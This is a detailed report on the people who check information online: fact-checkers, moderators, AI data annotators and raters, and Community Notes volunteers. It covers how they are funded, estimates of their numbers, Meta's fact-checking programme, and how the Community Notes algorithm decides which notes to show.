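# Who checks information in the age of AI: where the workers are and who pays them

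## The people who check information and how they are paid

Verification labour is the human work of judging whether online content is true, whether a platform's rules or the law allow it, or whether an AI system's answer is good. Four groups do it. Fact-checkers are journalists or researchers who investigate public claims and publish their findings with sources. Content moderators decide whether a post may stay online. Data annotators label text, images, audio or video used to train or test AI systems, and those who score, compare or correct a model's answers are called raters. Volunteers write and rate corrections without pay. The best-known volunteer scheme is Community Notes, which shows a user's correction on a post only when contributors who usually disagree find it helpful.

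No census covers the people who check information. Some have salaried jobs in newsrooms, some work shifts in outsourcing centres, and others work at home and are paid by the task. The companies that need their judgement often pay them through one or more intermediaries.

### One video, four kinds of worker

Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video in which a politician seems to admit taking bribes, and it spreads just before an election. A fact-checker looks for the real footage it was based on, questions the campaign and perhaps an audio specialist, and publishes an article setting out the evidence. Checking a single claim can take a day or more.

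Meanwhile a user reports a post containing the video, and the post joins the queue of a moderator who works from a rulebook. Moderators often have only seconds for each item and face hundreds or thousands of cases a shift, according to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the German development agency commissioned from the Aapti Institute. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a former moderator who read up to 700 sexually explicit and violent texts a day.

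When someone asks a chatbot whether a politician really confessed in a video posted online, raters have helped shape the answer by comparing rival responses to similar questions and marking the better one. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the outsourcing firm Telus, explained the work in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the US union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the two sets of results by how well they meet the user's need and by the quality of the pages. Chatbot raters also consider accuracy, tone, ethical norms and possible harm, according to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). A volunteer may also attach a note to the post with a link to the genuine footage, and other volunteers vote on whether the note helps.

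Fact-checkers and volunteers judge whether a video is true, moderators judge whether the rules allow it, and raters judge whether a model's output is any good. Passing one of these checks often doesn't mean passing another. A false video can be within the rules, and a truthful recording of a killing can break a rule on graphic violence. Raters may prefer another chatbot answer to an accurate one that is long-winded or misses the point of the question. So the number of moderators is a poor measure of how many people check facts, and the number of posts a platform removes is a poor measure of how many falsehoods it caught.

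Labelling training data is a fourth task. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) opens with an example in which workers have to sort and annotate material before a system can learn to write an autopsy report. These workers aren't checking claims or posts, but labelling also affects checking, because the automatic filters that flag hateful posts learned from examples that people had labelled. One batch of labels can affect many later decisions.

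The same firms, and sometimes the same workers, do several of these jobs. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identifies 17 firms active in moderation and annotation on the continent, and some of the workers have contracts as "customer service representatives" while they annotate data, moderate posts and answer customers. UN News (2026) reports that Ben Richards of UNI Global Union, an international union federation, separates content moderators from data labellers and annotators, but some workers do both kinds of work.

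### Four routes of money

In the larger programmes, technology companies most often hire workers through an outsourcing firm. Silva searched public sources for *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft used 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, although much of the work takes place in poorer countries. Some outsourcing firms also get workers from other firms. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies Google, employs some workers itself and takes others from at least seven staffing firms.

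Some moderators are also employed directly by technology companies, and the job can pay well. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, includes 19 moderators in the United States, of whom 42.1% worked directly for a major technology company and 58% earned $90,000 a year or more. This sample is too small to represent the industry.

Money that passes through a supplier can stop quickly. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, a large supplier that got about 30% of its revenue from Google. Google gave efficiency as its reason. A year earlier, US workers on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. After the contract ended, Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and Silva could not establish how many independent contributors lost work.

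On freelance platforms, a worker opens an account, sometimes passes a test, and picks from the available tasks. Once the client approves the finished work, the platform releases the payment and keeps a fee, according to the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* Rejected work usually earns nothing, and time spent waiting for tasks is often unpaid too. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of 160 US data workers, whose employers included both platforms and outsourcing firms, two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Most data workers in poorer countries find their tasks on global platforms such as Microworkers, Appen and ClickWorker, where they count as independent "work providers", according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a study of that country's place in the AI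 supply chain.

Platforms and outsourcing firms are hard to tell apart. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm, while GIZ lists it as a platform. GIZ distinguishes six business models, including internal systems such as Microsoft's, where staff post small tasks for outside workers recruited by other vendors. In September 2025 Uber began offering labelling tasks to its drivers in 12 Indian cities. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that laid-off office workers, underemployed writers and people who recently earned advanced degrees are also training AI models. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada, a Yale scholar who studies Venezuelan data workers, argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

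Fact-checking organisations pay their staff with money from platforms or donors. Meta's payments to outside fact-checkers are the best-known example. Government agencies, including defence agencies, buy labelled data, as do banks, insurers and health care companies, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. In China, public money also supports annotation centres. Platforms pay for the software that volunteers use but don't pay the volunteers.

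### Why nobody has a total

National statistics miss most of these workers. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* explains that labour force surveys seldom identify people who work through online platforms, and that tax returns do not reliably separate them from other self-employed people. The companies could fill part of the gap but mostly decline to. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

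Subcontracting can keep workers from knowing which company they work for. Du and Okolo mention Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a US company that sells training data to the big technology firms. These workers cannot tell researchers whose systems use their labels. Workers who have signed confidentiality agreements hesitate to describe their jobs at all. Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, asked the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, to limit such agreements in its convention on platform work.

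The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of workers. The World Bank's surveys found that online freelancers work on 1.83 platforms on average, so adding up the platforms' user numbers counts many people more than once. But several people share some accounts, because established workers hand out tasks to others who cannot yet get their own. The Bank estimates that there are 1.19 workers per account on average. That figure depends on an assumption about respondents who said they "sometimes" hire help, and other assumptions give estimates from 1.13 to 1.24.

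### What the estimates count

The published figures run from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, mainly because they count different people.

| Figure | Who is in it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 435 million | Anyone who did short online tasks or jobs for pay in the past year, worldwide | World Bank, survey of 2022 |
| 156.4 million | Those among the 435 million who did "microwork", meaning very small tasks | World Bank |
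| 154 million | People with an account on an online work platform | World Bank |
| 52 or 60 million | Account holders who are probably active | World Bank |
| Over 500,000 | Contractors whom Amazon advertises on its Mechanical Turk platform | Amazon, in Silva |
| About 200,000 | People in the US who earned money from data annotation in 2024 | Oxford Economics |
| Tens of thousands | Moderators and annotators in India | UN News |
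| "Likely tens of thousands" | Data workers who train the large general-purpose AI models | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |

The World Bank's range of 154 to 435 million covers all online gig workers, including web designers and translators. It is the figure most often misused. Du and Okolo present it, rounded, as a count of "data laborers", and O'Sullivan (2025), in *"Magic" AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*, calls it the workforce that labels data for AI.

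The upper figure comes from a survey the Bank's team ran between June and August 2022. The team collected 7,015 complete replies from internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries, 956 of them from online gig workers. It weighted the replies to each country's online population, used web traffic to extend the result to neighbouring countries, and arrived at 412.5 million people outside North America. It then added 22 million for the United States from older research. Compared with labour force data, the estimate for people whose main work is online gigs was 6% too low in the Philippines and close to 20% too high in Vietnam. With occasional workers included, it was more than four times too high.

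The lower figure is based on registrations. The team gathered user numbers for about 60% of platforms, predicted the rest from web traffic, and divided the total by 1.83. Many account holders never work, so the team estimated active workers from each site's monthly visitors, excluding those who left immediately and assuming that about three quarters of the rest were workers rather than clients. This produces an estimate of 52 million active workers, though the same chapter's conclusion gives 60 million. An earlier estimate by Otto Kässi and colleagues, which the Bank cites alongside its own, was only 14 million.

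Only some microwork involves checking information. The 156.4 million microworkers include people who moderate posts, label images and verify data, but also people who solve captchas (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), fill in surveys, or like and share posts for a fee. Paid likes and shares may add to moderators' work. Most microworkers spend under ten hours a week on these tasks.

The narrower counts are also uncertain. Scale AI paid for the Oxford Economics study, which combined Scale's data with an estimate of the whole US market. That estimate ranges from $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion, and the study uses the midpoint. If headcount moves in line with revenue, the market range alone implies anywhere from about 140,000 to 260,000 people. Most of them do annotation alongside other work or study. In the accompanying survey of 914 people on a Scale platform, 94% had other professional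 or academic activities, and the study finds only 9,000 full-time jobs in the industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity guess that a smaller group numbers in the "tens of thousands", and they add that public data cannot settle the number.

The evidence suggests that at least a few hundred thousand people earn something from moderation or annotation in a year. Salim Wagner and colleagues, like GIZ, write of millions, which is plausible, but neither source gives a count. These figures don't cover fact-checkers or volunteers, and none of them groups workers by the language of the material they judge.

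### Five questions for each case

Individual programmes and cities are easier to study than the whole field, and they can be compared by asking where the workers are, who pays them, which languages they cover, how they are treated, and whether their number is rising or falling.

Pay for the same job varies widely by country. According to GIZ, contractors in the United States earned around $15 an hour on tasks for ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya doing similar work for the same company earned under $2. The payer also matters because whoever holds the contract can end it, as at Appen. Workers cannot judge a post in a language they don't understand. Du and Okolo report that Facebook hired only a few moderators for millions of users in Afghanistan and removed less than 1% of the hate speech there.

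Conditions are hard to compare across firms. Fairwork, a project based in Oxford and Berlin, has scored pay, contracts and workers' rights at four of the 30 suppliers on Silva's list, and all four got less than 5 out of 10. Scale AI says the method is too subjective.

Money and jobs can move in opposite directions, so the trend has to be examined case by case. Oxford Economics expects the US annotation market to grow by about 25% a year until 2030. But in the summer of 2025, Scale AI dropped 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors, a month after Meta announced that it would buy 49% of the company and Google moved to cut ties with it.

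## Fact-checkers, Meta's programme and the donors

Fact-checkers are probably the smallest of the paid groups and the easiest to map, because two organisations keep track of them. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University in the United States, has kept a database of fact-checking projects since 2014. The International Fact-Checking Network, part of the nonprofit Poynter Institute in Florida, accredits organisations that sign its code of principles and asks them each year about money and staff. Neither gives a headcount, but together their data show where fact-checkers work and how much they depend on one customer, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

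### Where the projects are

*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026. That is more than twice the total of about 180 in late 2016, but below the peak of 464 in 2024. Only 10 projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, whereas openings and closures had been roughly equal over the previous two years.

The Lab keeps finding older projects it had missed and adding them to its totals for past years. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) reported 451 projects at the end of 2024, a total since revised to 464. The published counts of 443 in June 2025 and 437 in June 2026 therefore suggest a fall of little more than 1%, but the fall is about 4% on the revised figures.

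The counts by continent come from different years. Those for Asia and North America are from an older census by the Duke Reporters' Lab.

| Continent | Projects | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 139 | End of 2024 | Ryan |
| Asia | 124 to 130 | 2021 to 2023 | Duke Reporters' Lab |
| North America | 90 | 2023 | Duke Reporters' Lab |
| Africa | 66 or 67 | End of 2022 to end of 2024 | Ryan |
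| South America | 38 or 39 | End of 2022 to end of 2024 | Ryan |
| Australia | 4 | End of 2025 | Ryan |

Every continent except Australia lost a handful of projects in 2025, so their ranking by number of projects has probably not changed. The Lab's older census counted only about 55 African projects for 2021 to 2023, and later revisions added roughly a dozen that were already working. Europe has about twice as many projects as Africa and about half the population.

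India has about two dozen projects and the United States has 61. Ryan does not break down the 70 languages, so a language with one checker counts as much as English.

The census also leaves out staff and output. Adair and Stencel (2016) explain in *How We Identify Fact-Checkers* that the Lab looks at many attributes of an organisation before adding it, but each organisation counts as one, whatever its size. The Indian news site The Quint has six or seven fact-checkers who publish around ninety stories a month, according to a former deputy editor writing in the Columbia Journalism Review. The British charity Full Fact published about 643 fact checks in a year, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. The Washington Post's Fact Checker was a newspaper column, which the paper dropped after its main writer, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025.

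The closest measure of output is ClaimReview, a tag that many fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines can recognise them. Publishers tagged about 40,500 articles in the first five months of 2024 and about 38,000 in the same months of 2025, or around 250 a day worldwide, excluding fact-checkers who don't use the tag.

### From a flagged post to a rating

About a third of the projects in the census took part in Meta's third-party fact-checking programme in early 2025. Meta started the programme in December 2016, after criticism that people were using Facebook to spread propaganda, and still pays outside organisations in most of the world to rate posts.

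Suppose the fake video of a politician admitting to bribes, described earlier, appears on Facebook in a country where the programme runs. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025), software first looks for signs that a post may be false, such as users reporting it as false information or comments expressing disbelief. Meta may show the post lower in people's feeds until fact-checkers review it. PolitiFact, a former US partner, says Meta also searches by keyword during major news events.

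Fact-checkers then choose from the posts Meta has shown them, following their own editorial standards, and can add posts they have found themselves. They do the reporting and publish an article on their own site. According to *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025), a guide from the French news agency AFP published in Dhaka Tribune, the organisation then enters the article's web address into an interface Meta provides. This links the article to the post, and the post gets a rating.

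The rating decides what Meta does next:

| Rating | What users see | Reach of the post | Use in ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | A notice linking to the article | Cut dramatically | Rejected |
| Partly false | A notice linking to the article | Cut by less | Rejected |
| Missing context | A notice linking to the article | Generally not cut | Rejected |
| Satire or True | No notice, but Facebook attaches the article | Not cut | Allowed |

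Meta does not delete the post, but tells people who have already shared it about the article. It lifts the penalty if the author corrects the post. Pages and accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered posts can temporarily lose advertising income and recommendations.

Most of the programme's reach comes from software that copies checkers' labels onto matching posts. Once a checker has rated a video, the software looks for identical or nearly identical posts and gives them the same label. Meta labelled more than 68 million pieces of content in the EU this way in the second half of 2023, according to *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*, an article from the Polish news site XYZ. The software generally leaves alone posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false statement true. Someone who rewords a false claim can therefore often avoid the label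 until a checker rates the new version.

A larger gap is that Meta does not apply ratings to posts by political figures. If a rival candidate posts the fake confession, checkers can still write about it, but Meta adds no notice to the post and pays them nothing for the article.

The evidence that ratings work is fairly good. XYZ cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 21 experiments in which warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief in false claims by 27.6% on average and sharing by 24.7%. Meta's own statistic, that 95% of users did not open labelled content, is much weaker evidence without a figure for unlabelled posts. Researchers led by a team at Sciences Po in Paris studied the programme itself and found that a rating can reduce the reach of a false post, perhaps partly because users change their own behaviour. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at AFP's French desk for 18 months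 from December 2021. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported the findings in an article whose writer acknowledges helping to launch the programme in 2016.

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the programme in the United States and called the fact-checkers "too politically biased". He offered no evidence. The claim is hard for outsiders to test, because fact-checkers choose which posts to check and nobody publishes a list of the posts they passed over.

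### What Meta pays and where

Meta pays for each article that a partner links to a post on its platforms, but not for an article about a lie told on the radio, however many people heard it. Partners may still write such articles, but the scheme rewards them for choosing claims that circulate on Facebook and Instagram.

The amount Meta pays each fact-checking partner is secret. Demagog, one of its two Polish partners, told XYZ that a confidentiality clause kept it from discussing its contract. Meta said in 2022 that it had spent more than $100 million on fact-checking since 2016, according to Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg's pivot*. That is a little under $20 million a year. Meta declined to give a newer figure.

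Partners have little security. Meta can end a contract with one month's notice, according to the Hindustan Times, and it can also lower the fee. The Hindu's *Meta to cut pay outs to fact-checking partners in India* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the talks who said Meta had cut its Indian partners' pay for the next six months by a third to a half. A partner that gets half its income from Meta would lose 17% to 25% of its total income. The Wire reports that smaller Indian outlets that only do fact-checking may have to lay off staff.

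In the United States, where Meta had ten partners, the programme ended in April 2025. Elsewhere, many partners were still working in June 2026, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026), which covers the profession's annual conference in Vilnius. Estimates of the network's size before the US closure vary. AFP's guide puts it at 80 media organisations, and the Duke Reporters' Lab found nearly 160 projects. The Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact* refers to hundreds of partners in more than 115 countries. An organisation with several national desks may count once in the first figure and many times in the others.

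EU law helps keep the programme going in Europe. The Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission has said Meta should publish a risk assessment before it drops fact-checkers in the EU. Meta told XYZ in early 2026 that it had no concrete plans to end the programme in Poland or other European markets, but would not say how long its contracts run. In August 2026 Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check false claims about Spain's border at Ceuta, where nearly 100 people had died in a surge the month before. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the agreement to pressure from the EU.

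Other regions have less protection. In Latin America, 14 organisations, including AFP, take part in Meta's programme (Reta, 2026, *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina*). Meta is already testing volunteer notes as a possible replacement in 16 countries there (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*).

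### What fact-checkers say about their income

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) has the best evidence on fact-checkers' finances. Between 3 and 15 February 2026, the network surveyed all its accredited members about 2025. It received 141 replies from 71 countries, a response rate of 77.5%. That suggests the network has about 180 members, so the survey leaves out most of the projects in Duke's census. It also leaves out any organisation that closed before February, so the results make 2025 look better for fact-checkers than it was.

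Grants were the largest source of revenue, with an average share of 46.2%. Meta's programme followed with 34.3%, down from 45.5% in 2024, and the share from TikTok's similar programme fell from 11.9% to 5.1%.

The network asked each organisation to divide its revenue among 11 sources, totalling 100%. Averages that included every organisation would also add up to 100%, but the published averages add up to 128.3%. The report does not explain why. The most likely reason is that organisations that left a line blank were excluded from the average for that line, which would inflate the share of any source that only some organisations have.

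In the same survey, 85 organisations answered a question on how much of their revenue came from Meta, in bands such as 26 to 50%. The average is just under half if we take the middle of each band and leave out those who weren't sure. Since 56.2% of organisations take part in the programme, Meta's average share across all organisations would be about 28%, some six points below the published figure for its share.

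The drop from 45.5% may also be exaggerated. In the 2025 census, Ryan described the earlier figure as an average among participants only. If that is right, the two years' figures cover different groups. The share of organisations taking part is a safer guide, and it fell less, from 61.4% to 56.2%. All of these figures also give each organisation equal weight, whether it has $20,000 a year or $1 million. They show how exposed a typical organisation is to Meta, not what share of the field's total money comes from Meta.

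Many organisations depend heavily on Meta. Of the 85 that answered, 37.7% drew more than half their revenue from the company, and 21.2% drew more than three quarters. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, whose main source of revenue was Meta, is among those in trouble. Francisco reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (2026) that its founder, Dulamkhorloo Baatar, has turned to government bodies and private companies for work, including a project with the police against online scams. This work keeps the outlet alive, but some of it is with a government whose claims the outlet may need to check.

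In the survey, 67.2% of organisations described their finances as vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis, for example because they had trouble meeting payroll. Together, these groups make up the 76% in the survey's headline. Only 22.6% considered themselves sustainable. The network defined "vulnerable" to include dependence on a single funder or on short grants, so the category covers organisations that are publishing normally and could continue for years.

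In 2025, 38.3% of organisations cut full-time employees and 23.4% added some, compared with 14.9% and 42.6% in 2024. The share of organisations checking climate claims also fell, from 75.2% to 55.5%, as did the share checking every other topic.

Of the 141 organisations in the survey, 61.7% have ten or fewer full-time employees and 15.6% have more than 30. The survey groups organisations into bands by number of employees, and counting each organisation at the bottom of its band gives a total of about 1,400 full-time employees. The true total is probably well above that, but some of these people will be editors, trainers or managers. Even if the organisations outside the survey employ as many again, the world has only a few thousand professional fact-checkers. The survey has no figures on their wages.

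### Grants, public money and news agencies

The largest category in the survey, "grants", does not identify the payers because it covers governments, foundations and companies. One of the biggest payers was USAID, the US foreign aid agency. When the US government closed it in 2025, media funding shrank, particularly in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Poynter (2025) reported that fact-checkers in Latin America had lost many journalism grants at the same time. In Mongolia, Baatar lost money twice, because USAID was a major supporter of a second organisation she runs.

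The International Fact-Checking Network also gives out money, and 53.3% of the organisations in its survey had received some kind of support from it. Its Global Fact Check Fund began in 2023 with grants for particular projects, after Google and its subsidiary YouTube had given the network $13.2 million. In 2025 the fund switched to paying for basic running costs, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants. Poynter announced that 51 eligible organisations applied in the first such round and 25 received $30,000 each. Nine were in Europe, six in Latin America and two in sub-Saharan Africa. For an organisation in the survey's most common budget band, $100,001 to $500,000, a $30,000 grant covers 6% to 30% of a year's spending.

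The European Commission partly funds the European Digital Media Observatory, a network whose regional hubs bring fact-checkers together with researchers. This money is limited to Europe, which already has the most fact-checking projects.

Large news agencies can spread the cost of checking over a bigger business. AFP had 150 fact-checkers publishing in 26 languages in January 2025, far more than almost any specialist outlet. But AFP is one of Meta's partners, so its fact-checking desk also risks losing Meta's money.

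Fact-checkers get little of their money from readers. Full Fact received over 5,000 public donations in a year, but Peter Erdelyi, a Budapest media executive who has studied 20 organisations in the field, told the Vilnius conference that only two or three of them are funded by donations alone. He advises fact-checkers to sell services, such as monitoring false claims for insurers. Of the organisations surveyed, 96.4% have no paywall on their fact checks.

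### One closure and one opening

Logically, a British company founded in 2017, raised almost £30 million to fight false news with AI and human checkers. In 2021 it became a fact-checking partner of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Its Ireland-based outlet, Logically Facts, published the checks. Meta and TikTok later ended their contracts, for "commercial reasons" according to press reports cited by UKTN (2025). The company laid off dozens of people and went into administration, the British form of insolvency protection, in July 2025. A firm run by one of its early investors immediately bought its technology and brand and kept just over 50 full-time jobs, but Logically Facts stopped publishing.

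The lost contracts explain the timing of the decision, but perhaps not all the reasons for it. BusinessCloud quotes a source who told the Times of India that fact-checking for platforms "was not an attractive business" and that Logically was already winding it down in favour of corporate and government clients. On its website, Logically had begun to promise customers early warning of risks. Its technology survived because it had other buyers, but nobody else was paying for the public fact checks, so they ended.

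Thibitisha Fact, whose name is Swahili for "confirm", began publishing in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in early 2025, as Meta was closing its US programme. Laurent Bigot, a journalism professor quoted in Dawn, says several earlier African outlets, including Balobaki Check in the same country, started only to join Meta's scheme. New outlets now have a harder start. Meta takes only accredited partners, and the International Fact-Checking Network reserves its running-cost grants for accredited members, so a new outlet has to find other money first. Ryan does not say who funds Thibitisha Fact or how many people it employs, and the census can include projects with neither secure funding nor secure staffing.

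allAfrica's *Behind the Facts 2025* describes African fact-checkers who take longer to verify each claim because governments restrict public data.

### Languages and AI tools

Fact-checkers are increasingly publishing in more than one language, even as they cut staff. In 2025, 60.6% of the organisations surveyed did so at least occasionally, up from 52.5% the year before. AI may be part of the reason, since 55.5% use it for translation. The survey did not ask which languages they work in, and an organisation that publishes software-translated articles in a language may not be looking for false claims in it.

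Only 5.1% of organisations said they did not use AI at all, down from 20% in 2024, and 53.3% had built it into their normal work. Research is the most common use. But 48.9% named high costs as an obstacle, and 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English. Nearly half (49.6%) called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge. Only 2.9% had a formal agreement with an AI company, so hardly any earn money from chatbots that may draw on their articles.

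### Harassment, lawsuits and government pressure

Of the 137 organisations that answered, 65% had faced harassment or threats in 2025, down from 78%. Abuse most often came through Facebook, which also provided much of their income. It reached individual employees at about four in five of the affected organisations, and 17.1% of those changed how they worked, for instance by altering bylines or pausing coverage. Support had improved, but 44.5% of all organisations still had no formal policy on harassment.

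The share of fact-checkers facing lawsuits over their journalism, however, rose from 16.4% to 20.4%. In response to a question the network had not asked before, 29.2% reported pressure, restrictions or interference from governments. More than 80 of the projects in Duke's census work in countries that Reporters Without Borders considers particularly dangerous for journalists, including India's two dozen.

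Pressure also comes from the United States. A State Department memo of 2 December 2025 told consular officers to look for evidence that applicants for H-1B visas for skilled workers had taken part in "censorship" of protected expression (Molloy, 2026, *Ten Years After "Post-Truth," Fact-Checking Is "Censorship"*). According to Poynter, the US government's claims about USAID gave political cover to a crackdown on independent media in Eastern Europe.

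Some fact-checkers face physical danger. Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo in the Republic of the Congo, received threats after reporting on the anniversary of the 1982 bombing of Brazzaville's airport, and left the country without her family. In January 2026 she told the Spanish newspaper El País that she was safe but faced "significant material and administrative hardship".

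## Community Notes in Latin America

Meta's fact-checking partners in Latin America could lose their contracts to Community Notes, a system run by unpaid volunteers. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing it in Mexico and all 15 Spanish-speaking countries in Central and South America. People there can sign up to write and rate notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but Meta won't publish the notes during the test. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, once the company is confident the system works, it will consider publishing notes in these countries and moving away from paid fact-checking.

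Meta has set no date for this. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* quotes a spokesperson as saying there were no changes to the fact-checking programme "at this time". *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites press reports that contracts for 2026 were already in place, though with less money.

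Meta began testing Community Notes in the United States in March 2025, and three weeks later it started showing notes and closed its fact-checking programme there, according to *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), an AFP report in the Buenos Aires Times. The Latin American test has gone more slowly. It was still a pilot on 6 November 2026, when the regional digital rights group Derechos Digitales published its column *Las notas comunitarias de Meta y los riesgos para los derechos humanos*.

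Meta's Community Notes feature works in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. Meta left Brazil, its largest market in the region, out of the test even though the feature supports Portuguese. It doesn't support any of the region's Indigenous languages, not even Guarani, which most Paraguayans speak.

### From a draft to a published note

Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, with a verified phone number or two-factor login. Meta turns away people who have broken its most serious rules or repeatedly broken others. It admits the rest from a waiting list gradually and at random, which makes it harder for an organised group to join all at once.

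Suppose that Meta has fully launched notes in Peru and the fake video of a politician admitting to bribes appears there. A contributor writes a note of up to 500 characters with a link to a source, and other contributors rate it "helpful" or "not helpful". A contributor's ratings count only after they have rated ten notes. If enough people who usually disagree find the note helpful, Meta puts it under the post and alerts some of the users who commented on the post or shared it. More ratings can remove the note during the next two weeks, after which its status is fixed. The post's author can ask for a second group of contributors to review the note.

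Unlike a fact-checker's False rating, a note does not reduce the number of people who see the post. But contributors can add notes to politicians' posts and to opinions, which Meta exempts from fact-checking. If a rival candidate shares the fake confession, a volunteer can therefore add a note to the post, while a paid fact-checker cannot rate it. Volunteers cannot add notes to advertisements.

### How the software ranks a note

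Meta built its system on the open-source code behind X's Community Notes. The code does not simply count votes. It predicts every rating from four quantities:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The average across all ratings is μ. The rater's leniency, i_u, is higher for people who mark most notes helpful. The note's helpfulness is i_n. The last term is the product of the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's viewpoint, f_n. Both can be positive or negative, so the term raises the predicted rating when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways.

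The software estimates these viewpoints from the record of who rated what, choosing the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. People who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up with opposite signs. Meta told the Board that it uses only past ratings for this, not likes or follows. A note appears if i_n is high enough. X's documentation gives a threshold of about 0.4, while Meta has told the Board only that a note must pass a "certain threshold".

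In an invented example with 100 raters, 80 support the politician in the video (viewpoint +1) and 20 oppose him (viewpoint −1). All have average leniency, so i_u is 0, and μ is 0.2. One note calls the video fake and insults the opposition. Another only links to the original footage.

| Note | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | All raters | Viewpoint f_n | Helpfulness i_n | Shown? |
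|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the insult | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Link only | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.55 | Yes |

For the note with the insult, the prediction has to be 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents. So 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0, which gives i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5. The note is more popular overall, but much of its support comes from one side, and the formula attributes that part to viewpoint. The note with only a link gets 75% support from each side, so 0.2 + i_n = 0.75 and i_n = 0.55.

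This example leaves out the penalty for large values, which matters most when a note has few ratings. The penalty works like a few extra ratings, here assumed to be four, that pull i_n towards zero. If only eight people rate the note with the link, four from each side, and three in each group find it helpful, i_n falls from 0.55 to 0.55 × 8/12, or about 0.37, and the note stays hidden. With 80 raters split in the same proportions, i_n is 0.55 × 80/84, or about 0.52, and the note appears.

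A small language community may also have active raters on only one side. Their ratings then don't show whether they approve of a note because it is good or because it suits their views. X's code penalises the helpfulness term five times as heavily as the viewpoint term, so it attributes most of their approval to viewpoint, and a note can stay hidden even if every rater approves of it. A language can therefore have good volunteers and still publish very few notes.

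Several groups that wrote to the Board presented evidence from X that notes in languages other than English are far less likely to get ratings or to appear. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group that analysed X's public data from January 2021 to March 2025, found that the share of English notes that were published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the Spanish share rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. Volunteers had written more English notes than raters could handle. Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers, so its improvement is weak evidence that notes in much smaller languages, such as Guarani, will do better.

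Meta could get enough raters by pooling them from all 16 countries. The software would then have to fit the political divisions of Argentina and Venezuela onto the same scale, and most people rating a note about a local dispute might know nothing about it.

### How many notes appear, and when

In September 2025, Meta said that 70,000 US contributors had written 15,000 notes and that it had published about 6% of them, or roughly 900. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, interprets the 50,000 as published notes. If that is right, the number of published notes grew more than fiftyfold in a year, but there is only about one for every 28 contributors.

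Mündges, who has coordinated Europe's network of fact-checkers, compares the 50,000 with the 49.34 million posts in the EU that carried fact-checking labels in 2025. This exaggerates the gap, because one fact-check can label thousands of copies. He also writes that each copy of a post needs its own note. According to Meta's page, though, software finds identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, and the note is added to them only after enough contributors agree.

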